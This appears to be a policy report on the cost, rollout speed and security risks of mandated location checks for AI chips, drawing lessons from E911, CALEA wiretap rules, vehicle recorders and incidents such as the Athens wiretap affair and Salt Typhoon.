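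The logging device also saves its owner money on paperwork, and the agency expected companies to save more this way than they spent on the devices. A crash recorder gives the driver no such saving, and a location check on an AI chip would probably be closer to the crash recorder, unless customers valued the information for their own security.

European tachographs offer a fairer comparison because the same type of device goes into new and old trucks. The price of a new truck includes the tachograph, while the owner of an old truck has to buy the device, pay an approved workshop to remove the old tachograph and install and calibrate the new one, and do without the truck during the work. Retrofitting therefore adds the cost of labour and lost work on each truck.

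E911 let carriers put these costs in handsets or in the network. With the handset option, most of the cost was in phones that customers would eventually have bought anyway, and it grew with the number of phones. With the network option, the carrier paid for equipment that could locate both old and new phones. Call centres had costs under both options because they had to be able to receive and display coordinates, so counting only the cost of handsets understates the total.

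### What a location check for AI chips might cost

The earliest and lowest estimate comes from IAPS, which estimated in a 2024 study that a software-only scheme based on reply times would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. IAPS assumed that existing chips could do this without new hardware. It recommended starting by showing only that a chip is not in a restricted country, which is much easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere.

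Transformer reported a larger IAPS figure, based on 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, before any spending on firmware or staff. At that price, $1 million would pay for only 13 servers for three years. The two figures are compatible only if the cheaper scheme uses far fewer servers or much less expensive ones.

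CSET's work suggests a similar range. According to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique by the free-market R Street Institute, CSET estimated that 39 to 500 landmark servers would be needed. At $25,000 each, 39 servers would cost just under $1 million a year. The main reason to pay for more servers is to improve accuracy.

All these costs are small compared with the value of the chips. AI Frontiers mentions smugglers who sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia, or roughly $37,500 a chip. If the most expensive network, at $12.5 million a year, covered 100,000 chips, it would cost $125 per chip each year, about 0.3% of that price. With a million chips, the cost would fall to $12.50 per chip, although heavier use might require more capacity.

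But servers are only part of the cost. Somebody also has to write and test the firmware, install it on machines that customers are using, and investigate when a chip fails the check or stops replying. A strict test that fails many honest owners would save money on servers but spend the savings on investigations. The low estimates leave out this work, so they are best read as lower bounds.

CSET concluded in September 2026 that location checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". To compare methods, its researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of the scenarios.

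Inspection costs rise with the number of sites because an inspector has to travel to each one, while a landmark server can check one more chip for almost nothing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reaches a similar conclusion and recommends reserving on-site visits for high-risk exports or chips whose replies look suspicious.

The simulation supports choosing timed replies over inspections, but it doesn't show that either is worth the money. That depends on how much smuggling a check would prevent, and Feldgoise said the deterrent effect was unknowable. CSET also warned that the shortcomings of location checks had received too little attention.

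### What the congressional estimate leaves out

The Congressional Budget Office estimated the cost of the Chip Security Act in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), using the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. The office expected BIS to need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to write regulations, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. At an average of $240,000 each a year, they would cost $12 million over 2026 to 2031.

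That is about $2.4 million in a full year, or roughly half a percent of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for BIS in fiscal 2027. The office also expected a few more penalties for export violations, which would affect the budget by less than $500,000 over ten years.

The office did not estimate what the security features would cost industry. It said the bill contains a private-sector mandate that falls below the legal threshold of $214 million a year, which is easy to misread as a finding that the features would cost less than that.

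The office left out any location feature, audit or legal attestation that BIS might demand of a licensed exporter. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need a BIS licence, and BIS has no duty to grant one, so the office does not count a new licence condition as a mandate under the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act, the law that defines these thresholds. The mandate it did count requires other companies in the supply chain to give BIS information on request, which the office expected them to have readily available.

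CALEA shows why the omission matters. The government's administrative costs were a small part of the total there too, and the large sums went to software and privately owned equipment. If BIS accepted a signed statement from the exporter, private costs might be trivial. They would be higher if it required firmware updates and a worldwide server network, and higher still if it required new circuits.

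Some of the private spending has already happened, since Nvidia introduced location software called Fleet Intelligence in 2025. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require the tool for cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. Nvidia has not given a start date or said what the requirement will cost it or the operators who have to run the tool. A later mandate would need little new design work if it accepted Fleet Intelligence, but Nvidia would have to pay for a second system if the mandate rejected it.

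### No price yet for a new on-chip feature

Nobody seems to have published a cost per chip for a new hardware feature such as a tamper-resistant meter. The cost would include engineers' time, space on the silicon, testing, and any delay to the product. The delay could be the largest item if engineers added the feature late in the design, because a major change takes two to three years. If they planned for it from the start, they could fit it into their existing work.

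For location checks, the choice between hardware, firmware and software mainly affects where the chip signs its reply. According to R Street Institute's summary of CSET's comparison, signing in ordinary software is cheapest but least secure, signing in dedicated hardware is most secure but cannot help chips already in use, and CSET recommends firmware as a compromise. R Street objects that changing the protected part of the chip would create security risks.

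All three cases need the landmark servers, which are the largest published cost of a location scheme. Building the signing function into new hardware would not remove that cost. It would protect the key better, and its price has to be judged against that benefit.

### When retrofitting is cheaper

Adding a feature later often costs more, but there are two important exceptions. The first is a feature that can run on a small number of shared machines. A carrier that changed its network for E911 did not have to modify its customers' phones. The second is a feature that existing devices can gain through a software update. If a million chips already hold a signing key and can take a firmware update, adding a feature to each extra chip costs almost nothing. Designing a special circuit into the next million chips could easily cost more, even with no installation to pay for.

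The other exception is a feature that only some units need. Suppose it costs $20 per unit in the factory and $500 afterwards. Building it into 100,000 units costs $2 million, the same as adding it later to 4,000 of them, so retrofitting is cheaper if fewer than 4% of units will ever need the feature. The FBI used similar reasoning when it gave priority to switches in the areas that mattered most to investigators. For AI chips, a rule might cover only exports, or only the countries that smugglers use most. The saving depends on knowing which units matter, and a targeted retrofit would miss the chips that owners are hiding.

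Retrofitting costs the most when the equipment lacks a necessary part that nobody can add from outside. Owners can install a tachograph in an old truck, but nobody can add a circuit to a finished GPU. Unless a separate device attached to the server could do the same job, the retrofit would cost as much as a new chip, about $37,500 based on the value in the Russian smuggling case.

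## How long does a required feature take to reach most equipment in use?

Almost every E911 and CALEA deadline slipped, usually because another part of the system wasn't ready. The vehicle deadlines slipped less. But when a rule covers only new equipment, the feature spreads no faster than owners replace what they have, which can take decades for cars but perhaps only a year or two for AI chips.

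### E911: late phones and later call centres

The FCC's first deadline for reporting a mobile caller's coordinates, 1 October 2001, passed without a national service. By then the FCC had begun granting waivers because it was becoming clear that no carrier would meet the mandate, according to *E911 Remains Elusive*, an article in the trade magazine eWeek. Nextel and Sprint PCS, which had chosen to locate callers through their phones, were among the carriers that got their own schedules. The final target for carriers using that method was still to have locatable phones in the hands of 95% of their subscribers by 31 December 2005.

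Carriers saw that they would miss the deadline, and in 2005 two industry associations, CTIA and the Rural Cellular Association, asked the FCC for relief from it. The FCC refused about a year after the deadline had passed. Suspending it "would render meaningless the handset penetration requirement", the agency said, as reported in RCR Wireless' *FCC could fine Sprint Nextel, others for failing to meet E-911 mandate*. The FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007) addressed Sprint Nextel's request for two more years. The FCC denied that request and U.S. Cellular's request for six more months. In August 2007 it proposed fines for three carriers.

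| Carrier | Subscribers with locatable phones, end of 2005 | Proposed fine | Later progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint Nextel | 81% | $1.33 million | About 94.7% in January 2007 |
| Alltel | 84% | $1 million | 95% after 17 more months |
| U.S. Cellular | 89% | $500,000 | 94.84% of "core" subscribers by October 2006 |

Sprint Nextel blamed an unforeseeable software fault in Motorola phones, according to RCR Wireless' *FCC fines Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular over E911*. If so, part of its shortfall came from phones that had the feature but couldn't use it. The FCC was less sympathetic to U.S. Cellular, which it said had "inexcusably delayed" stronger measures until 2006. Kirby (2007) reported in *Sprint Nextel, Alltel, U.S. Cellular E911 Cases Referred to FCC's Enforcement Bureau* that the company was not sure whether a significant percentage of its subscribers had locatable phones.

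The fines were small. With roughly 50 million subscribers, Sprint Nextel was about 7 million locatable phones short of the target, and its fine came to around 20 cents for each of them. Giving those customers new phones would have cost far more, so a carrier that considered only the money would have waited for customers to replace their phones on their own.

Being able to locate a phone helped only if the call centre could receive the coordinates. Dale Hatfield, the FCC's former chief engineer, spent six months from April 2002 investigating the delays at the agency's request. In *A Report on Technical and Operational Issues*, he described a system with many dependent parts and nobody in charge of the whole. Carriers had to deliver locations through an ageing landline 911 network to thousands of local call centres.

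*Telecommunications* (2003), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that nearly 65% of the more than 6,000 call centres could receive the rough Phase I location, but only 18% had the precise Phase II location with at least one carrier. Officials in 24 states expected to finish Phase II by 2005, and the rest gave later dates or none. GAO named funding and coordination as the main obstacles. By its next report, in March 2006, the Phase II share had risen to 57%, and three states told GAO they needed more than five more years.

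Both the phone and the call centre had to support precise location. If 81% of one carrier's customers had locatable phones and 57% of call centres could use the data, at most 46% of the pairings between a customer and a call centre (81% × 57%) could produce a precise location. The true share may be lower because the 57% includes centres that had Phase II with only one carrier, which might not have been the caller's. Large centres may well have upgraded first, in which case the share of calls that could be precisely located would have been higher.

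AI chips could have the same problem. A location check needs a chip that signs replies, landmark servers within useful range, and officials who follow up on suspicious results. If 90% of chips had the feature but the servers could usefully check only half of those, coverage would be 45%.

### CALEA: the standard arrived too late

Congress gave carriers four years to make their networks ready for wiretaps, and that time ran out before manufacturers had the equipment.

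| Requirement | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Core wiretap functions | 25 October 1998 | The FCC moved the date to 30 June 2000 because compliant equipment was not available |
| Six extra functions from the FBI's "punch list" | 30 September 2001 | A federal appeals court sent four of the six back to the FCC in 2000. The FCC suspended the deadline, justified the functions again and set a new date of 30 June 2002 |
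| Packet data | 30 September 2001 | The FCC moved the date to November 2001, then let carriers apply for individual extensions, which ran into 2004 |
| Broadband and internet telephony | 14 May 2007 | The FCC kept the date |

The first delay was almost inevitable. The industry committee finished its standard in December 1997, ten months before the deadline, and one carrier estimated that developing the software would take 18 to 24 months. Even at 18 months, manufacturers would have had to start by April 1997 to meet the deadline, more than seven months before the committee finished the standard.

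The later delays came from disagreement over what the requirement should include. Privacy groups and carriers went to court to challenge the extra functions the FBI wanted, and manufacturers had little reason to finish software that a judge might make unnecessary. For packet data, the industry still had no agreed way to separate addresses from message contents.

Nearly four years after CALEA's extended deadline for the core wiretap functions, carriers had activated the software on only a small minority of landline switches, by the FBI's rough estimate. This was partly because CALEA set no firm deadline for older switches.

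The lack of a technical standard could delay an AI chip rule early on. No published standard yet specifies how accurate a location check must be, which part of the chip must sign the reply, or who may request the check. If the deadline ran from the day a law passed, the time spent settling these points would count against it. Starting the clock when the standard is final would give manufacturers a predictable period to comply, but also a reason to prolong the argument over the standard.

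### Vehicles: one feature needed no mandate, another took two years

US carmakers put crash recorders in nearly all their new cars without any law requiring it. When NHTSA proposed in 2012 to require them, it estimated that about 96% of model year 2013 cars and light trucks would have one anyway. By model year 2017 the figure was 99.6%, and in February 2019 the agency withdrew the proposal as unnecessary.

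Carmakers had their own reasons to install recorders, which cost little to add and helped them investigate crashes and defend themselves in court. Nvidia similarly added signing keys and secure boot to its chips because customers wanted them. Location checks and usage meters offer buyers less, so they may not spread in the same way.

A retrofit can go quickly when owners have to carry it out, as it did with US trucks. Trucking companies had two years from December 2015 to install electronic logging devices. After the deadline, inspectors could cite drivers who lacked one, but state enforcement agencies agreed not to take them off the road for it until 1 April 2018. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration reported that inspectors checked nearly 300,000 drivers in the weeks after that date and cited fewer than 1% for lacking a required device.

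That 1% counts only drivers who needed a device, not the occasional users and drivers of old trucks that the rule exempted. Even so, the retrofit reached nearly all the drivers it covered within about 28 months. If the rule had covered only new trucks, and trucks lasted 15 years on average, it would have reached about a sixth of trucks in that time.

Europe's tachograph deadlines slipped by months. New trucks needed the second version of the smart tachograph from August 2023, but the Galileo satellites were not yet sending the authentication signal the device uses to detect fake positions. A regulation passed that year allowed a transitional version. For the retrofit due at the end of 2024, the European Commission and national authorities agreed on two months' leniency because many operators could not get the device fitted in time.

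Inspectors could see at the roadside whether a truck had the device, which made enforcement much easier than for phones or telephone switches. An AI chip in a private data centre is harder to find, although a chip that responds to a location check identifies itself.

### How a factory-only feature spreads

Suppose a rule applies only to new equipment, and that every new unit has the feature from some date onwards. The easiest case is a fleet of constant size in which each unit lasts L years. Owners replace a fraction 1/L of the fleet each year, oldest first, so after T years the share with the feature is

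share = T / L

up to a maximum of 100%. If units last ten years, the feature reaches 30% of the fleet in three.

A growing stock behaves differently. Suppose it grows by a factor g each year and owners retire almost nothing. If there are S units when the rule starts, there are S × g^T units after T years. The S old units still lack the feature and all the others have it, so

share = 1 − g^(−T)

If g is 2, the stock doubles in a year, so half of it is new and the share is 50%. After two years the stock has quadrupled and the share is 75%.

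Both formulas are special cases of one that allows for growth and retirement together. If sales grow by a factor g each year and every unit lasts exactly L years, the share after T years, for T up to L, is

share = (1 − g^(−T)) / (1 − g^(−L))

When L is long and growth is fast, the denominator is close to 1, so the formula is approximately the one for growth alone. When there is almost no growth (g close to 1), it is approximately T / L.

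### Cars and phones as tests

Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have around 285 million on the road. Sales therefore replace about 5.6% of the fleet each year, which implies that a vehicle lasts about 18 years. At that rate, a required feature that no existing vehicle has would reach about 28% of the fleet after five years and 56% after ten.

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) combined records of which models had each feature with national registration data. It forecast later years from the rates at which vehicles of each age had left the road over the past 30 years, and assumed that new registrations would grow by 0.7% a year.

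Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, became compulsory on new US light vehicles in September 2011. By 2023 it was available on 80% of registered vehicles. The formula gives about two thirds for those 12 years. One would expect the real figure to be higher because carmakers had been fitting the feature since model year 1995, and it was standard on 23% of new models by model year 2004.

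The formula is less accurate as coverage nears 100%. It predicts 95% coverage after 17 years, or about 2028, even if no cars had the feature when the requirement took effect, but the Highway Loss Data Institute doesn't expect 95% until 2034. Owners don't retire cars strictly by age. A ten-year-old car may be wrecked in a crash while a 25-year-old pickup stays in use, so the last few percent of vehicles without the feature take a long time to disappear.

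Rear cameras have been required on new US vehicles since May 2018, and the institute expects 76% of vehicles to have them in 2028. The formula gives 56% for those ten years. The institute's figure is higher because many cars had cameras before the rule. Front automatic emergency braking, which many carmakers voluntarily promised to make standard, first appeared in model year 2006 and was on an estimated 28% of vehicles in 2023. It is forecast to reach 95% in 2045, nearly four decades after the first models.

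A mandate speeds this up only modestly because it affects just new cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute (2015) estimated that requiring some crash-avoidance features from model year 2016 would bring 95% coverage forward by up to six years. Crash recorders will spread slowly in Europe for the same reason. The EU has about 250 million cars and registers roughly 10.5 million new ones a year, so replacing them all at that rate would take about 24 years. Recorders became compulsory in every new car in July 2024, and ten years later the rule alone would have reached about 42% of cars.

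People replace phones much faster, but phones fit the simple formula, T / L, even less well. Under the FCC's revised schedule, all new digital phones had to be locatable by the end of 2002, and carriers had three more years to reach 95% coverage. If customers kept a phone for two years on average, T / L would have predicted full coverage by the end of 2004.

The formula fails because it assumes that the oldest phones always go first. Suppose instead that every phone has the same chance of replacement in any month, whatever its age. The old phones then shrink by a constant proportion, and the share with the feature is

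share = 1 − e^(−T/L)

where e is about 2.718. For three years and an average lifetime of two years, this gives 78%. For an average lifetime of 18 months, it gives 86%. The three carriers that the FCC fined had reached 81%, 84% and 89%, so the formula is about right, though the fit is loose. Some locatable phones were on sale before the end of 2002, and waivers had let some carriers start late.

On this assumption, 95% coverage takes three average lifetimes. The FCC's target was realistic only if customers replaced their phones about once a year, or if carriers paid to speed up replacement. Alltel's progress also fits. At the pace it had kept until it reached 84%, the formula gives about 23 more months to reach 95%. Alltel, facing a possible fine, took 17.

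### AI chips: coverage in a year or two

The research group Epoch AI estimates the number of AI chips in the world from company accounts, analysts' reports and other disclosures. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could in theory perform the same number of basic operations per second. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which around 16 million were probably running. Cumulative sales had tripled that year.

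Growth has since slowed a little. Computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in *AI chips*, a running collection of Epoch AI's research. Epoch AI also reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. The two recent figures are consistent, because when sales grow at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at the same rate.

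If g is 2.6, a feature in every new chip would reach 62% of the world's AI computing power within a year and 94% within three. The table compares this with other growth rates, including a hypothetical sharp slowdown in the bottom row.

| Yearly growth factor | Basis | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | Computing power, trend from 2022 to 2025 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
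| 2.6 | Computing power, latest year | 62% | 85% | 94% |
| 2.3 | Slightly slower growth | 57% | 81% | 92% |
| 2.1 | Number of chips, year to September 2025 | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| 1.5 | Sharp slowdown | 33% | 56% | 70% |

Judging by these shares, grandfathering would delay coverage much less for chips than for cars. Even in the bottom row, a chip feature would spread further in three years than a new feature in American cars would in twelve.

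The row for the number of chips needs care because chip numbers and computing power grow at different rates. Epoch AI's quarterly sales estimates add up to about 9.2 million AI chips sold by September 2024 and 19.3 million a year later, a 2.1-fold increase. The computing power of those chips rose 3.3-fold over the same year because each new generation is much more powerful. The two measures can differ a good deal even within a few months. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPUs rose about 65% by number while their computing power doubled.

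Quarterly sales were roughly flat in the four quarters to September 2025, at about 2.5 million, 2.6 million, 2.4 million and 2.7 million chips, so the number of chips was not really growing exponentially. If companies kept selling 10 million chips a year, a feature introduced at the end of that period would be in 34% of chips after one year, 51% after two and 61% after three. The jump in TPU shipments suggests that unit sales have picked up since, but the simple formula can easily overstate how many individual chips a rule has reached.

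The right measure depends on the rule's purpose. A regulator who wants to know where large training runs could happen should measure computing power. A regulator who wants to trace smuggled chips has to account for each chip, and older chips that can't respond to a location check still need to be inspected individually.

New chips also take time to enter operation. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take one quarter to install. If they take two quarters, the estimate falls to about 12 million. If chips with the feature take three months to get from the factory to data centres, they make up 51% of running computing power one year after they start leaving the factory, rather than 62%.

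### The chips left behind

Even when a high share of the chips in use have the feature, a large number can still lack it. Under a factory-only rule, every chip sold before the start date lacks the feature for as long as it runs, and the number of such chips grows by a factor of g for each year the start date is delayed.

AI chips equivalent to 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025. If that total grows 2.6-fold a year, requiring a feature in every chip sold after the end of 2026 would leave 52 million H100-equivalents without it. Starting one year later would leave 135 million without it, and starting two years later would leave 352 million. In all three cases, 94% of the total would have the feature three years after the start, so a government that reported only the percentage would miss the increase in chips without the feature.

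The revoked US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. A run of that size would occupy about 40,000 H100s for three months, assuming that each sustains a third of its peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. The 52 million H100-equivalents that a requirement starting at the end of 2026 would miss could in principle carry out 1,300 such runs at once. Nobody could assemble most of those chips for such runs, because cloud companies and AI developers are already using them, but an evader would need fewer than one in a thousand of them for a single run.

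How much the remaining old chips matter depends on what the rule is meant to prevent. If it is meant to stop a country from overtaking the leading developers, old chips matter less each year, because the leaders train on growing numbers of newer chips. If it is meant to stop anyone from training a model above a fixed level of capability, old chips stay useful, and may become more so as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach that level.

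These calculations start when every new chip has the feature, which can be well after a law passes. A feature that needs new circuits must also wait for a new chip design (a later section covers the lead times). At 2.6-fold annual growth, two years of design work would multiply the number of uncovered chips by almost seven. A firmware feature could start much sooner and would leave far fewer chips uncovered, though it might be less secure.

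### What retirement, resale and slower growth change

The growth formula ignores retirement. Epoch AI's totals do too, on the grounds that chips sold in the last two years make up most of the stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI hardware generally lasts several years, though the exact lifespan is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. If so, some chips are lasting longer than the three years that O'Gara and colleagues assumed, since a chip sold in mid-2023 is now well over three years old.

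Retirement barely affects the percentages. With g at 2.6, the combined formula gives shares of 62%, 86% and 95% after one, two and three years if equipment lasts five years, and 65%, 90% and 100% if it lasts three.

Retirement age matters much more for the chips that lack the feature. With a three-year lifetime, the 52 million uncovered H100-equivalents would all be gone by the end of 2029. With a five-year lifetime, some would still be running two years later. Data on car registrations and phone replacements suggest that some chips would stay in use longer than in either case, since some owners keep equipment well past its average life.

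Resale could keep chips without the required feature in use even longer. A cloud company that replaces its H100s after three years may sell them to a smaller operator that keeps using them. E911 had a similar problem, because subscribers with old phones could take them to another carrier. Resale could also move chips without the feature to owners the regulator doesn't know about, possibly in another country.

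Slower growth would weaken a factory-only rule more than retirement would. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. It also expects spending on AI hardware and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. At that level, spending can't keep growing at its recent pace for long unless the economy grows much faster.

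If spending stopped growing at the end of 2026 but chips continued to provide about 30% more computing power per dollar each year, as they have historically, the companies' sales would rise from 32 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 42 million in 2027, 54 million in 2028 and 70 million in 2029. The total by the end of 2026 would be 52 million. A feature included in all chips sold from January 2027 would then cover 44% of computing power after one year, 65% after two and 76% after three, compared with 62%, 85% and 94% if spending kept growing.

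A slowdown would make waiting less harmful, because fewer chips would enter use before the rule began. With flat spending, a delay from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028 would raise the number of uncovered chips from 52 million to about 148 million, instead of 352 million. Governments that expect the boom to continue therefore have the strongest reason to act early. Those that expect it to end soon have more reason to want a retrofit, since they can't count on new chips to greatly outnumber the old ones.

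All these figures are for a rule that covers every new chip in the world, but the Chip Security Act would apply only to exported ones. Epoch AI's import records suggest that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. If that pattern held and makers added the feature only to exports, it could never reach more than about 28% of the world's stock. Makers might put it in every chip to avoid producing two versions, but the bill would not require it.

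## Do required access and tracking features make equipment less secure?

A feature that spreads quickly through the equipment in use can spread a weakness just as quickly. Intruders may take over a required function, companies may find other uses for its data, and buyers may stop trusting the equipment. Most of the evidence on intruders comes from telephone networks, because the law required carriers to build in a way to listen to private calls.

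### Athens: a wiretap function the carrier had not bought

Between August 2004 and March 2005, somebody tapped about 100 mobile phones on the network of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile carrier. The targets included the prime minister and his wife, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists and an employee of the US embassy. *The Athens Affair* (Prevelakis and Spinellis, 2007) reconstructs the case from hundreds of pages of testimony to a Greek parliamentary committee.

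Ericsson, which made Vodafone's switches, supplied lawful wiretapping in two parts. One runs in the switch and copies a call to a second line. The other is an optional management program in which the carrier's staff enter each court order. Each part keeps its own list of wiretaps, and an auditor can compare the two lists. A wiretap on the switch's list with no matching order is probably illegal.

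Vodafone Greece had not bought the wiretapping option and did not have the program for managing wiretaps. But in early 2003 its technicians installed a general software upgrade on switches already in use. The upgrade included the part that copies calls, as Ericsson mentioned in a letter that came with the software. This gave the switches a dormant wiretap function, and Vodafone had no second list of wiretaps that could reveal misuse.

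In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three of Vodafone's exchanges. The software used the dormant function to copy calls to phones the intruders controlled, and it hid the wiretaps from Vodafone's staff. In January 2005, a change to the intruders' software stopped some text messages from getting through, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why. Ericsson reported the illegal software on 4 March.

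Vodafone then lost much of the evidence. It removed the software within days, which almost certainly warned the intruders. An upgrade wiped most of the access logs, staff destroyed visitor records under a routine policy, and the exchanges stored their activity logs for only five days. In December 2006 a Greek regulator fined the company €76 million. Prevelakis and Spinellis could not say who the intruders were or whether they had help from inside.

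According to Spinellis's *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, security researcher Matt Blaze saw the Greek cellphone scandal as evidence that wiretap interfaces in telephone networks attract abuse. Fellow researcher Steven Bellovin agreed but put more weight on logging and procedure. Blaze also remarked on the mysteriously missing records in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007).

Both interpretations fit the facts. The intruders wrote the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of code, so they might have been able to copy calls without Ericsson's function, though the function must have saved them a lot of work. The missing management program mattered at least as much, because it would have given Vodafone a simple way to check for illegal wiretaps. Greece's decree on procedures for lawful wiretaps took effect on 10 March 2005, two days after Vodafone's chief executive ordered the intruders' software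 removed. By then the function had been in the switches for about two years.

### Salt Typhoon: what officials have confirmed

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine US telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The break-ins became public in autumn 2024. The privacy group EPIC reported in *FCC Signals Possible Update to Wiretap Regulations in Light of Massive Breach* (2024) that it was "widely believed" the hackers had exploited the requirements of CALEA, the wiretap law.

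Officials have confirmed a narrower account. In a joint statement in November 2024, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, and copied "certain information" that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI (2025) repeated this the following April when it asked the public for tips.

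A senior FBI official told reporters on condition of anonymity that the hackers reached the wiretap systems that carriers run under CALEA, but that these were one of several targets and not necessarily how the hackers got in (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom espionage began with 'much broader' aims, officials say*, 2024). At two of the companies, investigators found that the hackers had been elsewhere in the network before they moved to the wiretap systems. The official did not rule out that they had entered through a wiretap system at another company.

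Press accounts went further than the official statements. Nextgov's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) described a breach of carriers' "wiretap request systems" over two years. Uren (2026) compared the reports in *American Diplomats to Fight Propaganda … on X* and concluded that the hackers got into the portals carriers use to track wiretap requests but could not control the wiretaps themselves. This is one analyst's reading, and the government has not published an account detailed enough to confirm or refute it.

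Even a list of wiretap targets would be very valuable to China. China could tell any agent on the list to stop work, and agents not on it could carry on with more confidence. Uren also pointed out that people can protect their calls by using encrypted apps, but have no comparable defence against the theft of wiretap records.

The government's own records were vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI began investigating unusual activity on a network it uses to manage wiretaps and other surveillance. It later classified the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a 'Major Incident'* (2026). CPO Magazine reported that, according to the FBI, the intruders had gained access through a third party. Uren described the breach as linked to China and the third party as a commercial internet provider.

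It's hard to say how much of this harm CALEA caused. The hackers would probably have stolen call records anyway, since carriers keep those for billing. Carriers would also have had some record of wiretap orders, because courts issued them long before the law passed in 1994. But CALEA required carriers to maintain a standard way to carry out the orders and deliver the results, which gave an intruder already inside the network a more valuable target.

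### The FCC's security ruling and its reversal

On 15 January 2025 the FCC tried to make carriers secure the networks around their wiretap systems. CALEA allows only authorised interceptions inside a carrier's switching premises. The FCC reasoned that carriers therefore had to prevent all other interceptions, whoever attempted them, and that this duty covered how they ran their entire networks. It said carriers were unlikely to comply without basic measures such as changing default passwords, limiting each employee's access and requiring more than a password to log in. A carrier that failed to fix known flaws would also appear to fall short.

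The ruling took effect immediately. At the same time, the FCC proposed requiring a much wider group of companies, including broadcasters and satellite operators, to write and follow security plans.

Both measures lasted ten months, until the FCC, under new leadership, withdrew them on 20 November 2025. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC said that it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, which it had not written, and that the provision covered switching premises, not whole networks. It also said that "interception" meant capturing communications in transit, whereas the January measures would protect stored data as well.

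The FCC also argued that the January ruling was too vague to improve security, and that cooperation was working better. Carriers had agreed to fix old or vulnerable equipment faster, tighten access and share more information about threats. Commissioner Anna Gomez was unconvinced, writing that Salt Typhoon had exposed "just how few incentives exist" to make companies fix their weaknesses (Gomez, 2025, *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez*).

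The FCC's legal argument has some merit because the Act does refer to switching premises, but its security argument is weaker. The FBI official described hackers who began elsewhere in the network and then moved to the wiretap systems, so a duty limited to the switching premises would not have covered the first stage of the attack. The FCC itself said that Salt Typhoon used publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, the kind of problem a duty to fix known flaws addresses.

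In September 2026, senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill under which government and industry would write telecom security practices within 18 months of its passage, and companies could choose whether to seek certification. Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*, quoted Cruz as saying that rigid federal mandates quickly become outdated.

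Two months later, a much older warning came out. CISA had commissioned a report, completed in June 2022, that described "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks, and withheld it for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden said publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the hacks. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers had not gotten into the networks through the weakness from the report that he asked about. One said they had used it only for some early reconnaissance.

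Federal law sets detailed requirements for carriers to support wiretaps but, apart from some disclosure rules and state laws, mostly lets them decide how well to protect the surrounding network. Lawmakers could avoid this gap with AI chips by putting security requirements in the same rule as the location check, including requirements for whoever runs the servers.

### Location data and crash data

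Companies that hold data lawfully can misuse it without any break-in. The four largest US mobile carriers had contracts with location aggregators, which collected customers' locations from the carriers and sold them to other businesses. In 2018 news reports revealed that people were abusing the data, and the FCC began investigating. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile roughly $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million for failing to protect the data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026).

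It is unclear how much of this data came from the 911 function, because the Congressional Research Service describes it only as customer location data. Every carrier knows roughly where a phone is, since it has to choose a cell site to handle the calls, and it could have sold that information without the 911 rules. But the rules also enabled carriers to locate phones far more precisely, and precise locations are worth more to buyers and more dangerous to customers. The mandate may well have made the data more attractive to buyers without creating the trade.

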